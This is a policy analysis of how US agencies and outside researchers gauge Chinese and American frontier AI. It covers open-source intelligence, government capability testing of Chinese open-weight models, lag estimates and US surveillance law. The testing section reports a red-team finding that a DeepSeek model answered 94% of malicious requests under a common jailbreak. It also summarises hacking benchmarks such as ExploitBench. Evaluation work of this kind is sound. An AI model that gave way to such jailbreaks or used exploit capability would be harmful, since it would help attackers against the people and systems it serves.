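Whether 10,000 chips is a lot depends on the comparison. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. An analyst could not learn from the financial accounts which training methods MiniMax has found or how good its unreleased models are.

### Regulatory filings, procurement notices and corporate registries

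China's regulators publish lists of the AI services they have registered for public use. Each entry names the company and the service, so it can reveal a new product or an unfamiliar developer. The lists omit test scores and models that companies use only internally. Because services are listed only after approval, a developer may have had its model for months by the time the entry is published.

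Procurement notices show who is buying AI. Chinese public bodies and some army units publish tenders describing what they want, then award notices naming the winner and often the price. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI-related contracts from the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies. Most of the suppliers were not on US sanctions or export-control lists, and analysts would not have found them through a conventional list of arms makers.

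Award notices usually appear weeks or months after a tender, but delivery can take much longer, and a contract may fail without announcement. The army also has strong reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off public websites. Published contracts are therefore better evidence of ordinary military demand than of the most advanced projects. A notice that mentions a developer's model may be for a reseller's product, in which case the developer might not know that the army is a customer.

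Corporate registries list a company's shareholders, directors and subsidiaries. They can link a new laboratory to a state investment fund or show that two apparently separate firms share an owner. Changes may take weeks to appear, and nominee shareholders can hide the real owner. The mainland registry contains little about holdings abroad. MiniMax's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and its controlling shareholders include companies in the British Virgin Islands. Investors learned of this structure from its Hong Kong listing documents.

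Matching company names is difficult. Zhipu's Chinese customers, foreign users and shareholders each know it by a different name, and until March 2025 its registered English name was Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Limited. If a database lists these names as separate companies, analysts could undercount Zhipu's contracts or miss a sanctioned subsidiary.

### Chinese media and social media

Interviews and social-media posts are the fastest sources. An engineer may complain on Weibo about a failed training run within hours, and founders sometimes tell Chinese technology journalists things that never reach the English-language press. These sources are also the easiest to misread, because founders talk up their models to attract investors and staff, outlets copy one another's rumours, and censors can remove the most interesting posts.

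Translation can also introduce errors. The headline of the GMT8 Press report on Zhipu's prospectus calls the company "Wisdom Map", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, so a search of English headlines for "Zhipu" would have missed it. Chinese accounts often give figures in units of ten thousand, and a careless reader can get a company's revenue wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, reports in English on Chinese safety research, government policy and developers' published practices. Its staff can attend events and talk to researchers whom a foreign analyst would only read about. They also work under Chinese law, which may make them cautious about military subjects. Their reports are most useful on what Chinese developers and officials say about safety, which many Western analysts neglect in favour of chips and test scores.

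### Satellite images and counts of computing power

Commercial satellites can photograph a building site every few days, so analysts can quickly spot a data centre under construction. They can estimate its power supply from its cooling equipment, substations and backup generators. The images cannot show which chips are inside or whether they are in use, and a finished hall can stand half empty for months.

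Surveys of data centres usually combine images with company and government records. In June 2025, Strider, a private intelligence firm, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a survey of 207 Chinese AI data centres, listing each one's address, operating status, computing capacity and main backers, according to The Washington Times (2025). One, about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan, runs assistants built on DeepSeek's models that can reportedly handle some 7,000 conversations per second. Strider linked the undersea centre's backers to the Chinese military and government.

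The survey is a useful overview, but we can learn little about frontier development from either of those findings. Answering 7,000 conversations per second means running a finished model for many users, which requires different planning from training a new one. "Ties" to the military can mean anything from a shared investor to a weapons contract. Strider also sells this kind of information to companies worried about Chinese espionage, so it has a commercial interest in finding such ties.

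Single sites can be easier to compare. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This is strong evidence of a gap between the two sites, but a Chinese developer that spreads its work over several sites or rents chips abroad could have much more computing power than any one building provides.

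Two ChinaTalk articles estimated the total computing power available to China by different methods. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. It arrived at the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100s, counting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. A companion article by a colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their known workloads and arrived at 2.8 million.

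The match between the two estimates provides limited reassurance, because the second writer had already seen the first figure and described the demand-side method as less precise, with much more guesswork. When an estimate depends on many uncertain choices, an analyst can easily stop adjusting them once the result is close to a figure they already know. A second team working without knowing the first team's result would be a better test. Chips' peak speed is also a poor guide to how much useful work they do, since they lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

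### The loss of access to Chinese data

Much of this research depends on Chinese databases, and foreigners have lost access to some of them. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, foreign users of the financial-data provider Wind and of commercial company registries could no longer see some records. Some government procurement sites also block visitors from outside China.

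The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank reports based on open Chinese sources, including some by CSET, had alarmed officials in Beijing and contributed to the restrictions. If that is right, analysts, like spies, can lose a source by revealing what they learned from it. An intelligence agency can keep its findings secret to protect the source, but think tanks exist largely to publish theirs.

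Researchers can work around the restrictions by using archived copies, buying data through an intermediary or asking someone in China to search on their behalf, but this carries risks. In March 2023 Chinese police detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients. Anyone in China who now looks up an AI company's shareholders for a foreign customer has to consider whether the police might treat the search as espionage.

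Chinese developers still publish papers and model cards in English because they want foreign programmers to use their models, and the Hong Kong exchange's documents remain open to everyone. Outsiders have lost more of the material on ownership, state funding and military purchases, so they may know a good deal about how a Chinese model works while becoming less sure who paid for it and which army units use it. Estimates that rely on old procurement data will become less accurate each year.

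### Who should do the work

The US government has monitored foreign public sources since 1941, when it set up a service to record and translate foreign broadcasts. Its successor, the Open Source Enterprise, is part of the CIA, whose director oversees open-source work across the intelligence community. The DIA manages open-source work for the armed forces, and several other agencies have their own teams. Until the end of 2013, universities and the public could subscribe to many of the government's translations. Most now circulate only among officials and contractors, so outside analysts often redo translations the government has already made.

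Critics argue that open-source work will always rank low inside agencies that prize secrets. Usher and colleagues recommended creating a dedicated open-source organisation, starting with a partnership between government and private companies. They also wanted agencies to buy commercial data much faster. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has also argued for a separate agency, but she was a senior adviser to Usher's group, so her support is not fully independent. A separate body could hire people without security clearances, including fluent Chinese speakers whose family ties abroad would slow a clearance, and give them ordinary internet access.

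The obvious objection is that outsiders already do this work well. The MiniMax estimate above needed no secret information, and most of the research in this section came from organisations far smaller than the CIA. Usher and colleagues themselves wrote that anyone with enough will, money and expertise can now rival a well-funded intelligence agency. If so, the government might do better to pay Epoch or CSET for more studies than to build a new bureaucracy that repeats their work.

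But some useful information is available only to a government. Zakaria argues that the US cannot know how Chinese companies use rented American computing power unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. Only the state can impose such a rule and collect the information. Agencies can also compare a public estimate with intercepted messages. If they learned that MiniMax had 30,000 chips, they would know that the estimate above had missed something and could look for the same mistake in estimates of other companies.

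No one outside government can tell which side is more accurate, because the agencies do not publish their figures. Zakaria hoped that the US secretly had a credible estimate of China's computing power and offered his own in case it did not.

The partnership is the more promising half of the proposal. Agencies could commission several outside teams to estimate the same quantity separately, check the results against secret information, and tell cleared members of each team where they had gone wrong. This would cost little and would show whether outsiders are as accurate as they appear. The case for a full agency depends more on access to Chinese data. As Beijing closes more databases, outside analysts will have less to work with, and a government body able to buy restricted records or obtain them covertly would become more valuable. But records obtained that way would no longer be open sources,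 and the agencies that already collect secrets could argue strongly that they should do the work instead.

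## Testing released Chinese models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign government can download a model and test it without stealing anything. CAISI and UK AISI published results from hacking tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 only a week after its release. But testers can only examine models that developers choose to release.

### How a test works

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest to test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the centre downloaded Zhipu's model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. Zhipu therefore could not see the questions or secretly swap in a different version. Testers lose both protections when they pay to use a model on its developer's servers, which is the only lawful way to test a model whose weights are private. Epoch AI lists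 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus among the models available only that way.

Testers then run the Chinese model and American models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Small setup choices affect the scores. CAISI gave every model the same basic software for using tools and capped how much text each could process, because a model with a bigger allowance can make more attempts. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and found that maths scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt the company supplied. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores. It also tested American models with their outer safety filters switched off, because a model that refuses to hack would otherwise appear incapable of hacking.

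Percentages don't translate directly into months. A ten-point gap can mean little on one test and a great deal on another, so CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance when its capability equals the task's difficulty. On the published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

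In the last step, CAISI finds an older American model with a similar score and counts the months since its release. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated an eight-month lag.

### CAISI's results

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training), compared with 8% for the American models. That December, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

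The table sets each Chinese model's score beside the best American score in the same comparison.

| Chinese model and date of report | Hacking | Programming | Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | Cybench: 40% v. 74% | SWE-Bench Verified: 55% v. 67% | 78% v. 92% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench: 40% v. 74% | SWE-Bench Verified: 56% v. 67% | 84% v. 92% |
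| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CTF-Archive: 32% v. 71% | PortBench: 44% v. 78% | 97% v. 100% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CTF-Archive: 39% v. 71% | PortBench: 42% v. 80% | 99% v. 100% |

Cybench and CTF-Archive consist of hacking puzzles. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether it can rewrite a program in another programming language. The mathematics problems are at advanced high-school level, and by 2026 the best models were solving nearly all of them, so the mathematics column no longer distinguishes between those models. CAISI replaced the hacking and programming tests with harder ones, so the table cannot show whether the gap in those fields grew between 2025 and 2026.

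CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. V4 Pro's overall gap was eight months, but that estimate used different tests, so the comparison may overstate how quickly Chinese models are catching up. For V4 Pro, CAISI included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and gave it as much weight as three mathematics tests combined. V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The score table for GLM-5.2 doesn't include a test of this kind, which probably makes the model look closer to the frontier.

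The joint UK AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never made the target run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less precise than CAISI's usual ratings because it rests on this one benchmark. In a CAISI report two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, so a model's score can shift by a few points between evaluations.

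### How many months behind

Britain's main public estimate is also about hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025.

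The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

For the second test, UK AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been the best model at hacking in its time. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, which is longer than the headline range suggests. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker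 evidence because it has fewer such tests, but long attacks are closer to the attacks governments fear.

The institute warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. A developer could train heavily on hacking and neglect biology, or the reverse. The institute also warned that future open models might not repeat the jumps in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, that puts Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened.

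On general capability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. Much of the difference comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it beats it in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. It also counts from the last day before a clearly better closed model appeared, while the comparison with GPT-5 starts from that model's release. The two estimates also cover different models, since Epoch AI's accompanying table has no score for V4 Pro.

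The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or because copies get into the training data, and on similar tasks. This raises the score more than the underlying skill. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it much weaker on tests missing from DeepSeek's report.

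An innocent explanation for some of the difference is that a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer. This explanation is less likely for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index of mostly public tests and matches GLM-5.2 to a closed model only 3.4 months older. CAISI's comparison gives six months. Estimates that use private tests are more useful to governments, which care about what a model can do on problems its developer has not seen. Based on those, six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the general lag in mid-2026.

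### From a released model to an unreleased one

A released model shows the minimum its developer can do, since the company may have a better one internally. Test scores may also understate what the released model can do. UK AISI said its set-up probably understated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An army with months to write custom tools might get more out of them.

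No public source gives the dates needed to work out how far ahead an unreleased model is, but a rough calculation is possible. Start with CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro and make three assumptions:

- DeepSeek finished V4 Pro two months before releasing it.
- American developers finish their models three months before release.
- Each side's internal models improve at the same pace as its public ones.

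On the day V4 Pro came out, DeepSeek's best internal model would then have been about two months ahead of it, and 8 − 2 = 6 months behind the best public American model. The best internal American model would have been three months ahead of the public one, so the lag between the two countries' best unreleased models would have been 6 + 3 = 9 months.

An official planning network defences needs the six-month figure, because it indicates how soon a Chinese developer could privately have a model as capable as today's public American ones. The nine-month figure is more relevant to who leads. Both depend heavily on the assumed delays. If DeepSeek had waited four months instead of two, the figures would fall to four and seven months.

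*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, documents a shorter delay: Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. Those two weeks cover only the final stage, since Zhipu had announced the model before its weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A human source who knew when a training run had ended could replace the least reliable number in the calculation.

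The government's testing adds a little more time. CAISI took five weeks to publish its results on Kimi K2 Thinking, three on GLM-5.2 and one on V4 Pro. These delays are now small compared with the uncertainty about when the developer finished the model.

A developer might also withhold its best model indefinitely, for commercial reasons or because the state asked it to. The calculation above would miss such a model because it assumes that every model is eventually released. American companies also hold models back, and Epoch AI notes that this could make its estimate of the gap between open and closed models too small.

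US agencies accuse several Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. A distilled model that can break into a network is just as dangerous as one developed independently, but its test score would exaggerate how well its developer could make progress alone. If American companies managed to block distillation, the developer might fall further behind, and a forecast based on past scores would not account for this.

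Distillation may also leave a model much better at some tasks than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber exploits. A developer might find it easier to copy good answers to common questions than the persistence needed for a long attack. However, shortages of computing power or training data could produce the same pattern, so a test score alone can't identify the cause.

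### Do the reports serve trade policy?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, and a report that makes Chinese models look weak could help to sell American ones. In CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the term "adversary AI". The following August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, and a report that makes Chinese models look dangerous could help to justify restrictions.

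The usual reply, which is mostly true, is that outsiders can check the methods. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and run the public benchmarks with the settings CAISI describes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran its own evaluation of GLM-5.2. Its report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, placed the model's hacking ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fits CAISI's finding.

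CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

Even the 2025 scores were less one-sided than Lutnick's summary in the accompanying press statement, and they are better evidence. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V3.1 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions and led by more on both mathematics tests. Opus 4 and GPT-5 were well ahead on hacking and programming.

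Outsiders still can't repeat every test, because PortBench is kept private to stop developers from training on its questions, and they can't obtain American models with the outer safeguards removed. CAISI says it chose its tests for V4 Pro in advance and did not pick them for their results. Outsiders could check such a claim about the next Chinese model if CAISI published the list of tests and their weights before evaluating it. For private tests, CAISI could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, so that auditors could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

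## What the law lets agencies do when the developer is domestic

A US agency can try to steal a Chinese developer's internal test scores. It would almost certainly break the law if it did the same to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose unreleased models may matter just as much to national security. American law protects US companies as well as citizens, so officials usually have to ask a domestic developer to share information voluntarily, unless a law requires the developer to provide it.

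### Limits on spying at home

When Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, it denied the agency police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any "internal security functions". Some members had feared creating a secret police. CIA officers still work in American cities and interview Americans who are willing to talk, but they cannot investigate an American company to find out what it is doing in the United States.

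The agencies ignored such limits for years. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters and kept files on anti-war protesters. For decades, three telegraph companies had also given the NSA copies of international telegrams without warrants, because the government asked. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which requires a special court to approve most electronic surveillance conducted inside the country for intelligence purposes.

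The rules that most directly protect AI developers are in Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, so the definition does not cover an American company's unreleased model. Agencies may collect information about a US person only in listed categories, such as public information or information given with consent, and under procedures approved by the attorney general. Inside the United States, they must use the least intrusive method feasible. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about US persons' domestic activities.

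The term "US person" covers companies as well as people. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* quotes FISA's definition, which includes any corporation "organized under the laws of the United States". Executive Order 12333 has a similar definition, with an exception for companies that a foreign government directs and controls. A private Chinese developer's California subsidiary may therefore count as a US person, but MiniMax's parent company in the Cayman Islands does not.

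The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution restricts searches and seizures, and courts apply it to companies' offices and papers as well as to homes. It is much harder to change than an executive order, which a president can rewrite without Congress. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups even when it claims a threat to national security. The court left open what rule should apply to foreign powers and their agents.

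The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a company from volunteering its files, and it doesn't protect what the company publishes. Agencies have also bought Americans' personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An agency could in principle buy phone-location records that show how late a developer's engineers work, but under Executive Order 12333 it would still need an authorised reason to collect them.

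The FBI has more freedom at home because it investigates crime and foreign spying there. If it suspects that an engineer is passing model weights to a foreign service, it can ask the FISA court for an order allowing it to read her messages. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A developer does not meet that test just by building a powerful model.

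### An analyst interviews a chief scientist

Suppose a CIA analyst who follows DeepSeek wants to know whether a training method in its latest paper would save as much computing power as DeepSeek claims. She calls the chief scientist of an American developer, tells him where she works and asks for his opinion. The conversation is lawful because she is asking about a foreign company and he has agreed to talk.

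Her legal position is weaker if she then asks about his own company's next model. He can consent to that question too, but it doesn't concern anything foreign, so the CIA would need another authorised reason to ask it. She may need some idea of the American standard to judge how good DeepSeek's method is, but she could not use the comparison as a pretext for building a file on his company.

The scientist's consent also has limits. He has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and he can't waive his employer's rights over its trade secrets, so a careful analyst would involve the company's lawyers. She generally couldn't take a job there under a false identity either, because Executive Order 12333 forbids agency staff from joining American organisations without disclosing whom they work for, unless the attorney general approves an exception.

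Even a lawful call to an American company may need approval. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, complains that analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they contact people in American industry, because agencies treat the contact as foreign intelligence collection. The article argues that the rules may have made sense when industry had less to teach the agencies, but that agencies should relax them now that companies lead in AI.

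The complaint is plausible, because a review lasting several weeks would discourage an analyst with one technical question and a close deadline. But the article gives no examples of delayed calls and no figures for how long approval takes. If the constraints are "self-imposed", as the article says, agency heads could speed up many reviews without new legislation.

Civil-liberties advocates can reply that the review protects people who are not on the call. The telegraph companies of the 1940s also cooperated voluntarily, but their customers had no say. An AI developer stores the private conversations of millions of users, and regular informal contact about research could lead to informal requests for those conversations. A company may not be entirely free to refuse if it depends on the same government for contracts and export permits.

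More than two dozen advocacy groups warned congressional leaders in a November 2026 letter that AI has made it cheaper and easier for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The letter is about surveillance and purchased data and doesn't mention interviews with scientists, so it supports the case for review only indirectly.

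A reasonable compromise would be for agencies to give analysts standing permission for unclassified conversations about foreign technology, provided that the analysts identified themselves and logged each call. Everything else would still need full review, including questions about customers or the company's own unreleased models. An analyst would also need full review before asking the scientist to find something out, for instance at a conference in Beijing, because he would then be working as her source. Inspectors could use the log to check whether analysts were using the exemption for other conversations.

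### Section 702 and incidental collection

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each person. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, limit their use of Americans' information and search what they have collected. The FISA court reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. Agencies then direct email, phone and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

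The intelligence director's office estimated that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Each target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. A DeepSeek engineer in Hangzhou who uses Gmail could qualify if the agency expected his messages to contain foreign intelligence, but an American developer could not. Agencies also may not target the engineer in order to read a particular American's messages, a practice known as reverse targeting.

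But when the engineer writes to someone in California, the agency collects both sides of the conversation. Lawyers call this incidental collection. The term can mislead, because agencies know it will happen and sometimes learn the most from a foreign target's American contacts.

In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must assist. The earlier law covered phone, email and cloud companies and other communications services. The new wording adds any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as restaurants and hotels. Congress made the change after the courts sided with a company, reportedly a data-centre operator, that did not fit the old definition. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording narrowly, but critics pointed out that the text covers many ordinary businesses. The Congressional Research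 Service notes that a bill now in the Senate, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again.

Section 702 probably covered AI developers that run chatbots even before 2024, because they store their users' messages. The 2024 change makes it easier to compel the data-centre companies that host AI models. Either way, the agency would be seeking a foreign user's communications, which might show that a Chinese military engineer was using the chatbot to write software. Section 702 doesn't give the agency a right to the developer's training logs or test scores.

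Congress let section 702 expire in 2026 after two short extensions. The law was due to lapse on 20 April. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that Congress extended it to 30 April because House leaders could not pass a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump had demanded. Congress then extended it to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The day before that deadline, the House rejected a third extension by 198 votes to 218. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because Trump had made Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence, and that some conservatives wanted reforms to the law.

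Collection has continued despite the lapse because the FISA court approved a certification in March, and the law lets it run for its full year. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Members of both parties were then trying to restore the law before the certification expires on 17 March 2027.

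If they fail, agencies could find it much harder to watch private Chinese developers through American companies. They would need a separate court order for each target and would have to show that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. An officer in the Chinese army would easily meet that test, but the engineer in Hangzhou might not, because he works for a private company and may have no role in government. The NSA could still intercept his messages outside the United States, where most of FISA does not apply.

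The lapse also affects Americans overseas. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that related powers to target Americans abroad expired at the same time. Those sections of the law had also protected Americans by requiring agencies to get a court's approval before targeting them. An American researcher in a developer's London office now appears to depend for protection on Executive Order 12333, which lets the attorney general approve surveillance of her without a judge if there is probable cause that she is a foreign power's agent.

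### A researcher in contact with a foreign target

Suppose the NSA is lawfully collecting the Hangzhou engineer's email when an American researcher in San Francisco emails him that her company's models now design most of its experiments. The NSA would then have her message even though it never targeted her.

An analyst may keep and report it if it meets the conditions in the court-approved procedures, for instance because it contains foreign intelligence. The fact that someone at DeepSeek knows this about an American company could qualify. In a report to policymakers, the analyst would normally "mask" the names, replacing the researcher's with "a US person" and her employer's with "a US company", unless readers needed them to understand the intelligence. A reader with a good enough reason can ask the NSA to reveal the names.

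The government has now learned something about an American developer by chance, but it cannot follow up as it would if the developer were Chinese. The NSA may not target the researcher, and it may not start collecting a second foreigner's email just because he also writes to her. The government has only her claim, which she may have exaggerated to impress a friend.

The FBI, however, could search the stored messages for her name if it had reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. It might suspect, for example, that the engineer was trying to recruit her. It would need internal approval and a written reason, but no warrant. By the FBI's count, such searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office called a slight increase.

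The official count may be too low. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises press reports about a FISA court ruling from March 2026 that is still secret. The judges reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law has required since 2024. If analysts who used the filters left no record, the official count probably omits those searches. The administration missed a 13 September deadline to release the ruling or a summary of it.

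The main dispute over section 702 is whether the FBI should need a warrant for these searches. Officials argue that a warrant would be slow and is unnecessary because the government has already collected the messages lawfully, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Opponents point out that FBI analysts have improperly searched for information about the 2020 racial justice protests, the Capitol riot of January 2021 and political figures. The courts have not settled the question. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored messages can raise a Fourth Amendment issue separate from collecting them, and a trial judge later ruled that some of the FBI's warrantless searches in the case were unconstitutional.

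For AI developers, a warrant rule would matter most in searches that cover many employees. If the FBI had evidence that a foreign service was recruiting the researcher, it could probably persuade a judge to let it search for her name. It would be unlikely to get approval to search for every member of her company's research staff. The current rules also forbid searches without a proper purpose, but FBI staff decide whether a search has one.

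### The White House asks about automated research

The president's national security adviser might want to know whether an American developer has handed most of its research to AI. That question is as important as any about DeepSeek, but intelligence agencies may not spy on the company to answer it, because it concerns a US person's domestic activities.

An agency may still hold relevant intelligence. If the NSA had intercepted a Chinese assessment of the developer, it could tell the adviser what Beijing believed, since that is legitimate foreign intelligence. But Beijing could be wrong, and the NSA could not check by breaking into the American company's network. The CIA also could not recruit one of the company's engineers to report on it.

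The adviser's quickest lawful method is to call the company's chief executive. The adviser could also ask CAISI for its test results. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability. But tests of a finished model reveal little about how the company does its research.

A vague question would allow a misleading answer. The chief executive might truthfully tell the adviser that AI writes most of the company's code, without mentioning that people still choose every experiment. He might also say that people set the research priorities and leave out that AI does nearly everything else. The Institute for Progress proposes more precise measures, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and how often people review or correct the AI's work on each kind of task.

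The think tank wants companies to publish such figures voluntarily and recommends against a law requiring this. Under its proposal, companies would have to disclose only their risk management, safety incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave, which would spare them from revealing much of their research to competitors. But a company that had just automated its research and wanted to hide this from competitors would have the strongest reason to withhold the figures.

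### What federal officials can demand

The federal government required reports from frontier developers for just over a year. President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

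Some rough arithmetic shows how high that threshold was. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and companies typically achieve around 40% of that in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The number of chip-seconds needed is therefore

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹

or about 69 million chip-hours. A company would have needed some 32,000 of these chips running for 90 days. MiniMax's entire research spending in 2025 would have paid for only about 85 million chip-hours, on the middle estimate from its accounts, and that covered all its experiments. The rule thus applied to very few companies.

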